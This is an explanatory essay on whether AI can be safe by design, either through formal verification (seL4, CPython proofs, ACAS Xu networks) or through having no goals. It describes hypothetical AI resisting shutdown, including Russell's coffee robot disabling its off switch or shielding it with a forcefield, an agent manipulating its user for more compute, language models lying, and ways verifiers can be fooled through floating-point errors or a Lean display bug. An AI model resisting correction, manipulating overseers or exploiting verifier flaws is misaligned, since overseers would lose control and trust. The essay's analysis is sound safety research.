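# Can AI be safe by design if it is mathematically transparent or has no goals?

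## The two claims: safety by proof and safety by absence of goals

An AI system is safe by design if its safety comes from how it was built rather than from finding and patching faults. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit founded by two cryptographers and an AI safety researcher, takes cryptography as its model. Codemakers once invented ciphers, saw others break them, and patched them. Later, researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that met those definitions under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI wants the same change in AI, arguing that testing can find failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent.

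Researchers have proposed two features that might make an AI system safe by design. One is mathematical transparency, which means that people can write down exactly what the system computes, or at least prove facts about its behaviour. The other is the absence of goals, which means that the system computes or predicts without preferring any outcome in the world. Both proposals are meant to address the worry that a very capable system might escape human control, but they rest on different arguments, which fail in different places.

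### The argument from proof

A specification is a precise statement, usually mathematical, of what a system must or must not do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or model meets its specification for every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a 2020 Future of Life Institute conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit, which formal verification would have exposed.

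The argument runs:

1. People can write a specification that forbids the behaviour they want to prevent.
2. They can prove that the system meets this specification in every situation the proof covers.
3. A system that meets a specification does nothing the specification forbids.
4. Therefore, in every situation the proof covers, the system will not do what people wanted to prevent.

Safety by proof is attractive because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent a machine becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". The argument also doesn't depend on the machine's goals, so if it works at all, it works even for a hostile machine.

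Premise 3 is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first two. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing, and they admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalise than a rule about passwords. Premise 2 is open to doubt because a proof concerns a mathematical description of a machine and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a proof of safety based on current physics could lose its relevance the next time physicists revise the theory. Yampolskiy goes further and holds that even if someone managed to build a safe real-world system, nobody could prove it was safe. The remarks he quotes in support mostly express doubt, and doubt about very complex systems doesn't settle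 what people can prove about simpler ones.

### The argument from the absence of goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A goal-free system doesn't choose in this way. The argument for its safety is shorter:

1. A system has a reason to resist or deceive people only if it pursues some outcome that they might otherwise prevent.
2. A goal-free system pursues no outcome.
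3. Therefore a goal-free system has no reason to resist or deceive people.

Here, an agent has a reason to do something when doing it scores higher than the alternatives on whatever measure governs its choices. An agent can have a reason in this sense without thinking or feeling anything.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, observes that every loss-of-control scenario involves a system that seeks goals. He proposes building a "Scientist AI", a predictor trained to have no goals.

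An AI with no reason to deceive could still deceive. Bengio himself points out that today's language models learn to predict how a person would respond, and people sometimes lie. A model could therefore produce a lie because it is a likely continuation of the text, even if the lie serves no goal of the model's.

### Two independent properties

A pocket calculator is both transparent and goal-free, which may be why the two properties are easy to run together. But transparency concerns what people can know about a system, and goals concern how the system selects its outputs. All four combinations exist, at least on paper:

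| | Pursues an outcome | Pursues no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state or prove what it does** | AIXI, an agent defined by one equation | seL4, the core of an operating system, which comes with formal proofs of its properties |
| **People cannot** | A language model running as an agent with access to tools | A neural network that labels photographs |

AIXI's goal is written explicitly in its equation, but it is still a goal. The photograph labeller does not pick labels for their effects on the world, though its designers may be unable to explain any particular label. So evidence that a system is mathematically transparent is no evidence that it lacks goals, or vice versa. Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals for checking AI systems by proof, depends on transparency, while Scientist AI depends on the absence of goals.

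### Why a machine might have no drives

The best-known argument against worrying about AI motives comes from Pinker and from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, whatever that goal is: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans do want to dominate rivals and amass resources, but in *We're told to fear robots* (2018) Pinker attributes this to natural selection, an inherently competitive process that produced both those desires and reasoning in one species of primate. Because engineers design AI systems rather than breed them in competition for mates and food, he sees no more reason to expect conquest from them than to expect jet planes to swoop down and seize cattle because they outfly eagles.

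In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun (2019) conclude from animal behavior that the urge to dominate is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans, also among the most intelligent animals, do not seek dominance. The males of both species fight over mates.

This is a good argument against the assumption that intelligent machines will also be ambitious. It falls short as a defence of the no-goals argument, because neither man describes a machine without goals. Zador and LeCun write that machine intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun lists planning actions to fulfil an objective among the abilities he wants in future systems. They argue that AI will lack the *drives* that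 evolution gave humans but will still pursue the tasks that people assign.

### Chess, coffee and the off switch

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and later Tegmark's co-author, had already argued that an assigned task is enough to cause trouble. His argument relies on instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goals include buying new trainers. Some instrumental goals, such as survival, serve almost any final goal.

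Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put the case simply. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play chess once someone turns you off, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources, making copies of yourself and refusing a change of goal. According to Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found such arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to model them formally.

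Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange from three years later in which Russell reduced the story to a toy model. The agent's only reward comes from the coffee. A human may switch the agent off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human intervenes with probability *p*, leaving the button alone yields an expected reward of 1 − *p*, while pressing it yields 1. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody programmed the agent with hatred or a survival instinct.

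LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would leave out a safeguard. If they subtract a penalty *c* for disabling the human, the agent presses only when *p* is greater than *c*, so a large enough penalty stops it from pressing at all. LeCun said that worrying about anything else is like warning that cars without brakes will kill people.

This repair has a limit, because a robot in the model could protect its switch without hurting anyone. Tony Zador, on LeCun's side, remarked that a sufficiently powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around the switch. It would incur no penalty and still get the full reward of 1, and people could not stop it. Russell answered that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. He generalised the point when Pinker objected that real artefacts serve many goals at once. Russell replied that many goals still add up to a single ranking of possible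 futures, and that any list will omit things nobody thought to mention, such as the colour of the sky. A powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever the list omits to extreme values whenever that helps with what the list contains.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks. He took this as evidence that people can change an objective when problems surface, while Russell took it as evidence that a competent company had deployed the wrong one. Both are right, but the case is little evidence of whether an AI would resist such a change, because a ranking algorithm of that kind had no evident means of opposing it. Bengio, who moderated, suspected that the two sides differed mostly in how much risk they would accept, since LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of getting the machines' values right and Russell was not.

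### What the coffee argument assumes

Omohundro's sentences all begin with "If your goal is". The argument that a system will resist shutdown requires that the system already pursues an outcome, that shutdown would interfere with that outcome, and that the system can foresee this and act on it. Its objective must also contain nothing that outweighs the gain from resisting.

The standard counterexamples each remove one of these conditions. Pinker notes that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it in a toilet, but an iPhone pursues no goal. He also notes that a bee dies when it stings, but its death protects the colony and so serves the outcome its behaviour evolved to promote. LeCun's robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have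 no meaning outside its search through possible moves, which means the program has no representation of an off switch. *Fetch the coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a machine following a hard-coded coffee routine might scald someone's ankle, but that the serious concern is a system that works out for itself how to get the coffee.

So the reply works against Pinker and LeCun, who expect machines to plan towards assigned objectives, but it doesn't apply to a system that really pursues no outcome. The no-goals argument therefore requires more than leaving out hunger and ambition. A designer has to leave out the pursuit of outcomes altogether and make sure it stays out.

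### What counts as human control

Both arguments offer a way to keep control, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that researchers seldom define the word. They define it broadly as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humanity could keep control of what it cares about without controlling AI directly, or lose it through disruption alone.

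A narrower definition is easier to test against particular systems. People control an AI system if they can stop, correct and redirect it, and it does not work against them. Policy documents use the term similarly. METR's example *Safety Security Framework* (2025) describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds the ability to audit and reverse what a system has done.

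The last clause of the definition comes from work on corrigibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *New paper: "Corrigibility"* (2014), applied the term to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They require three things of a system:

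- If the human requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
- The system leaves the human in a position to request shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping has a higher expected value for the human than continuing.
- Shutting down never leaves the human worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. Without this condition a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

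Carey and Everitt prove that any system meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Because the conditions concern behaviour, investigators can check them without access to the system's internals. But a system that manipulates its user could still pass. They describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. It could pass because the user would still, on balance, want it to continue. A check on control therefore has to look for deception and manipulation as well as a working off switch.

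Control under this definition does not require the absence of goals either. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a method for modifying nearly any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts correction. The method uses predictions of the reward the system would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. If the method works in practice, an agent could pursue goals and still let people change them.

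### Five objections

Critics of safety by design repeatedly raise the same few objections, and at least some of these apply to each case below.

- Wrong specification: the system does exactly what its specification permits, and the specification has left out something people care about.
- Generalisation failure: in new conditions the system behaves differently from what its training or testing suggested.
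- Acquired goals: training produces a goal-pursuing process inside a model although no designer specified one.
- Conversion into an agent: someone wraps a goal-free model in ordinary code that calls it repeatedly and acts on its answers, so that the combination pursues an outcome even though the model alone does not.
- Misuse: people direct a system that works as built, and remains fully under their control, to harm others.

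## Verified software: what a proof about a program covers

Programmers have been proving facts about ordinary software for decades, so there is a record against which to check the argument from proof.

### A function of a few lines

In the programming language Python, range(2, 11, 3) means the numbers from 2 up to but not including 11, in steps of 3. There are three of them: 2, 5 and 8. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, needs to work out how many numbers such a range contains. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, reproduce the function that does this. For positive steps it amounts to:

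```
if lo < hi:  return 1 + (hi - 1 - lo) / step
else:        return 0
```

The division drops any remainder, so the example gives 1 + 8/3 = 1 + 2 = 3.

To verify the function, someone first writes a specification that doesn't rely on the formula. It says that the result must equal the number of whole numbers *k*, starting from 0, for which lo + *k* × step is less than hi. The claim to be proved, called the proof obligation, is that the function returns exactly that number for every lo, hi and positive step that fit in 64 bits.

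The proof is short. If lo is not less than hi, no *k* qualifies, and the function returns 0. Otherwise *k* qualifies exactly when *k* × step is at most hi − 1 − lo. The largest such *k* is (hi − 1 − lo)/step, rounded down. Since *k* starts at 0, the total is one more than that.

The proof also has to account for how computers store numbers. A signed 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶³ − 1, but a range from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 in steps of 1 has 2⁶⁴ − 1 members, so signed subtraction would overflow. The C code uses unsigned numbers, which go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the answer just fits. A proof has to cover this range, but someone testing a few thousand everyday ranges would probably never try it.

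A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Other tools pass the statement to be proved to an automatic solver, but users often still have to supply hints, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). For example, if the function counted the members one by one in a loop, the user might need to tell the solver that after *n* rounds the current number is always lo + *n* × step.

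Suppose the specification requires only that the function finish without dividing by zero. The real function meets it, but so does a version without the "1 +". That version returns 2 instead of 3 for the number of members in range(2, 11, 3), so a program relying on the count would lose the 8. A version that always returns 0 also meets the specification. All three proofs would be valid, even though two of the functions return wrong counts.

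### What a checked proof takes on trust

Andrews and Zhang's proofs assume that the step is never zero, so someone still has to show that the rest of CPython never calls the function with a step of zero.

Their proofs are also about a copy of the code, because an AI agent rewrote each C function in Lean and Lean's kernel checks theorems about that version. If the copy differs from the original in some odd case, the program can be wrong even though the theorem is true. To guard against this, the project tests every copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and has a second agent review it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of those reports were for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

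The checking software has to be trusted too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a proof checker is a small program that people can verify in turn, which makes it nearly impossible to get an invalid proof past it. The code around this core checker, or kernel, is less secure. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The trick exploited a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text, not a fault in the kernel, and the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

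Verified programs are generally reliable in the parts their proofs cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program proved correct in Lean. The runs produced no memory errors in the application code, but they exposed two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

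### seL4: a verified operating system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. (This is a different kind of kernel from the one in a proof checker.) Its developers proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. It follows that the code has no buffer overflows, a common kind of bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Later proofs added security properties. If the system is configured correctly, for example, one program can't use the kernel to alter another's data without permission.

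*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. The developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. The developers later checked the compiled program as well, so they no longer have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the hardware. A processor with a faulty circuit, like the Pentium that Russell mentioned, could break seL4's guarantees even though every step of the proof is correct. The security proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, since a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

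A kernel like this could help people control an AI system, because it can confine whatever runs on it, however intelligent, to the memory and devices its owner has granted. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Formal verification of security properties, which might for example prevent the unauthorised removal of data, came ninth in importance. But the proof covers only the kernel, so an AI that its owner allows to talk to people could still lie to them.

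### Proofs for 123 libraries

The usual objection to verifying software was that it took too much work. Verifying seL4, a small program, took 20 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project that greatly weakens this objection. Anthropic, an AI company, and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, for instance to read images or compress files.

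The specifications came from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for crashes by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs. Each of these fuzz tests has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to the library. A fuzz test can show that the program didn't crash on the inputs it received. Anthropic and Theorem extended the no-crash requirement to every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

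According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property proved is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to fix the code first, the proof covers the fixed version.

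Each proof covers a test program built from a library and compiled for RISC-V, an open chip design. The program runs a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux. The proof doesn't apply to the same library compiled for the x86 or ARM chips in most laptops and phones. It also doesn't cover an application that calls the library in ways the fuzz test doesn't, or one where two threads write to the same memory at once.

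The property is also limited. An image library could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy it, just as the range function would never divide by zero even without its "1 +". Claude did prove a stronger property in at least one case. The compression format zlib already had a published standard, so Claude could prove that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to it.

Other teams are removing some of these limits. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for ARM chips. One of them is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. That property is much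 closer to what users want from the software than a guarantee that it won't crash.

### What cheap proofs leave expensive

Claude wrote 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the seL4 team. That ratio overstates the progress, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, which is a far stronger property than an absence of crashes. But going from decades to weeks is a huge change, and cost is no longer a good general objection to verifying conventional software.

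Somebody still has to decide what to prove. The Signal project produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because a checker verifies them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the chip behaves. A mistake in those lines could make the whole proof worthless, and the checker would not detect it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream, but does not feel much more confident in a system after hearing that it has been verified.

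AI has made it much easier to show that a system meets its specification, which is premise 2 of the argument from proof. It has helped less with premise 1, that the specification forbids the behaviour people fear. Engineers verifying a compression library can look up the standard for it, but nobody has published a standard for "does not harm people".

### Correct code and a successful landing

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that flaws in the code would not cause the lander's software to fail. This did not prove that the landing would succeed, because PropCheck did not model the descent through the atmosphere, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could have stopped even perfect software from working.

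About half of all Mars missions have failed, and *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect code would therefore have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40% at best. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a mission that escapes a software fault can still fail for another reason. If the causes are independent and software makes up a fifth of the total hazard, the failure rate with perfect code would be 1 − 0.5^0.8, or about 43%.

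These are averages over very different spacecraft, so they are weak evidence about Perseverance's own chances. Removing 7 to 10 percentage points of risk from an expensive mission is well worth doing, but it leaves most of the risk in place.

No comparable figures exist for AI, but there is reason to think that faulty code accounts for only a small share of the risks that worry Omohundro and Russell. The coffee robot disables its off switch because its program works. Proving that the program has no bugs would not make the robot safer unless the specification also ruled out tampering with the switch.

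### Is a proof of safety impossible?

Some critics make a stronger claim, that nobody could prove an advanced AI safe even in principle. The best-known version is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* by Alfonseca and colleagues. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of that argument to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953.

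Rice's theorem builds on the fact that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever does anything unsafe. Take any program that is harmless in itself and write a new one that runs it and, if it finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when the old one stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Rice showed that the same holds for any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have it or none do.

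CSER replies that engineers need to judge only the program they are building, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and people have proved a great deal about seL4, a much larger program. Engineers can also allow a checker to return "I don't know". If they run only the programs that pass, they will reject some safe ones but never run one that violates the specification.

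Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run arbitrary programs as subroutines, which would bring back the halting problem. CSER answers that engineers could build the machine so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. AI agents now routinely write and run their own code, but engineers can still limit what that code does. If the system stops every subroutine after a fixed number of steps, every subroutine halts. If a verified kernel blocks access to the network, engineers don't have to predict how a subroutine would have used it.

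So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a provably safe AI, but it also gives no reason to think that one would be useful. CSER concedes that complex programs can still have unforeseen consequences, and the systems people can check might turn out to be much less capable than the ones they can't. The theorem also doesn't settle whether anyone can prove much about a trained neural network.

Hasan (2026) presents a newer impossibility result in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

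Hasan encodes a single AI interaction (the input, the output and the policy it should obey) as a string *x*. *P*(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) is the string's complexity. The theorem is that if a fixed proof system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for all sufficiently large *n* it cannot prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

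The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. Then one could write a program that goes through all the proofs until it finds one of these statements, and prints the *x* in it. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. But it prints *x*, which the system has proved no program that short can do.

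This proof is sound, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above some level of complexity. Certifying an interaction means proving *P*(*x*), and the theorem only rules out proving *P*(*x*) *together with* the claim that *x* is complex. The impossibility comes entirely from the second claim. As Hasan notes, Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that proof systems cannot establish high complexity, and his result has nothing to do with safety.

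Suppose a car's policy is that it must never choose a speed above 50 km/h. The verifier only has to compare the chosen speed with 50, so it can certify every compliant interaction, even if the input is an enormously complex camera image. The same is true of any policy that a computer can check by a procedure that always finishes.

Hasan's proposed remedy is for each output to carry its own proof of compliance, which a checker then verifies. This design is sensible, but it uses the kind of fixed verifier that Hasan's corollary is supposed to prove inadequate. Verification does have real limits when no procedure can decide whether a policy holds, as with a rule that code the AI writes must never crash on any input. Some code will then obey the rule even though the verifier has no proof that it does. Engineers can handle this as they would under Rice's theorem, by blocking any code that arrives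 without a proof, although this will also block some safe code.

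## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proofs about a trained system

People wrote the code of seL4 and zlib, so they could say what each part was for. A neural network instead gets its behavior from a training algorithm, which adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No single weight has a purpose that anyone could put in a specification. Researchers can still prove properties of the trained network, and they have tried this most often on networks from ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn commands to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions.

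### A table squeezed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu originally took its commands from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

The system takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous command. The time can take nine values and the previous command five, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Each network takes the other five inputs and outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The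 system chooses the option with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

Each network has 300 hidden units, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 weights. A unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, then adds the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum forward. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

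### Turning a property into a search

Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so a fault could lie between any two tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that searches for a counterexample instead. To prove that no input in some region gives an unwanted output, the program needs four steps:

1. Write the region as limits on the inputs, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
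2. Write the unwanted output as an inequality, for example that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
3. Write an equation for every unit's sum, and a rule that the unit's output equals the sum if it is on and zero if it is off.
4. Search for numbers that satisfy all of these at once.

Any such numbers describe an input that violates the property. If the program proves that none exist, the property holds for every input in the region.

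The on/off rule makes the search hard. Everything else is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles linear constraints quickly. The rule also becomes linear once each unit is fixed as on or off, so the most obvious way to search is to try every combination.

The example that Katz and colleagues use has one input *x* and two hidden units, A and B. The sum at A is *x*, the sum at B is −*x*, and the network's output is A's output plus B's. That comes to |*x*|, the size of *x* without its sign. (Katz and colleagues write that the output always equals the input, which is true only when *x* is not negative.)

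Suppose someone wants to prove that every input between −0.4 and 0.4 gives an output below 0.5. The limits on the separate units are not enough to prove this, because each unit outputs at most 0.4, which would still allow a total of 0.8. The program has to split the problem into two cases.

- **A is on.** Then *x* is at least 0, so the sum at B is at most 0 and B outputs zero. The network's output is *x*, which is at most 0.4.
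- **A is off.** Then *x* is at most 0 and A outputs zero. The network's output is −*x*, which is again at most 0.4.

Neither case reaches 0.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

Trying every combination would have meant checking four cases here, and each additional unit doubles the number. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly for every network would also solve a huge family of other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows of such a method.

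Reluplex is practical because it can avoid splitting on most units. In the example, the state of A determined the state of B. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the rest. Reluplex also attempts to repair inconsistent values before it splits. Suppose the question is whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex sets everything to zero and then raises the output to 0.5. A must now output 0.5, so its sum must be 0.5, and so must *x*. The sum at B becomes −0.5, which switches B off. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, it split on a unit only after repairing it five times.

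### 130 proofs and 36 violations

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on most or all of the networks and six on a single network each.

| Situation | Requirement | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores 1,500 or less | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
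| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder far away (two properties) | "Clear of conflict" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
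| Intruder near, after "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 violations in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous command, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was at fault. The other violation was a real error, in which a network departed from the table on one input. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

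Proofs like these took a lot of computing. The 41 in the first row needed almost 110 hours.

### Rounding errors

Unlike Lean, Reluplex had no kernel to check its steps. It calculated with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected its figures when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness".

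Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness. They tested small image classifiers, not ACAS Xu, using a verifier called MIPVerify to check robustness, meaning that no change to an image's pixels within a set limit alters the network's answer. They took an image for which MIPVerify had confirmed robustness and dimmed it until the verifier could only just confirm it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer, and randomly adjusted the pixels by less than a millionth of their range until rounding errors made the network answer wrongly.

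Jia and Rinard tried this with 64 pictures and five ways of running the networks on ordinary processors and graphics chips, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, they found a picture that the verifier had ruled out. One method of calculation, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These cases are contrived, and an ordinary photograph is very unlikely to lie so close to the boundary. But the argument from proof is supposed to hold even for a hostile machine, and a hostile party can search for such cases. Jia and Rinard also designed a network that another verifier, CROWN, wrongly certified as robust. Anyone using CROWN to screen networks from an untrusted supplier would have accepted it. A verifier can avoid the problem by allowing for the worst possible rounding at every step, but the allowance has to match the software and hardware that will run the network.

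### Collisions that the properties did not rule out

Even if the arithmetic were perfect, the ten properties would leave much of the system's behavior unproven. Each covers a single run of a network, but the system runs again every second, and the aircraft move between runs.

One proof shows that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but it covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and closing speeds of about 1,940 feet per second or more. Two aircraft at the same altitude would then meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, too little to prevent a near collision, which means passing within 500 feet.

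Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole flights. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time, finding the positions that could have led to it given the commands the networks would issue. If a chain of these positions reaches back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, it describes a flight that starts at a safe distance and ends in a near collision. If no chain reaches that far, the system is safe. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They then replayed any dangerous flight on the original networks to check that the rounding had not caused the near collision.

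They assumed perfect sensors, commands followed instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. The search still found near collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, an intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the system turns the aircraft back into that path.

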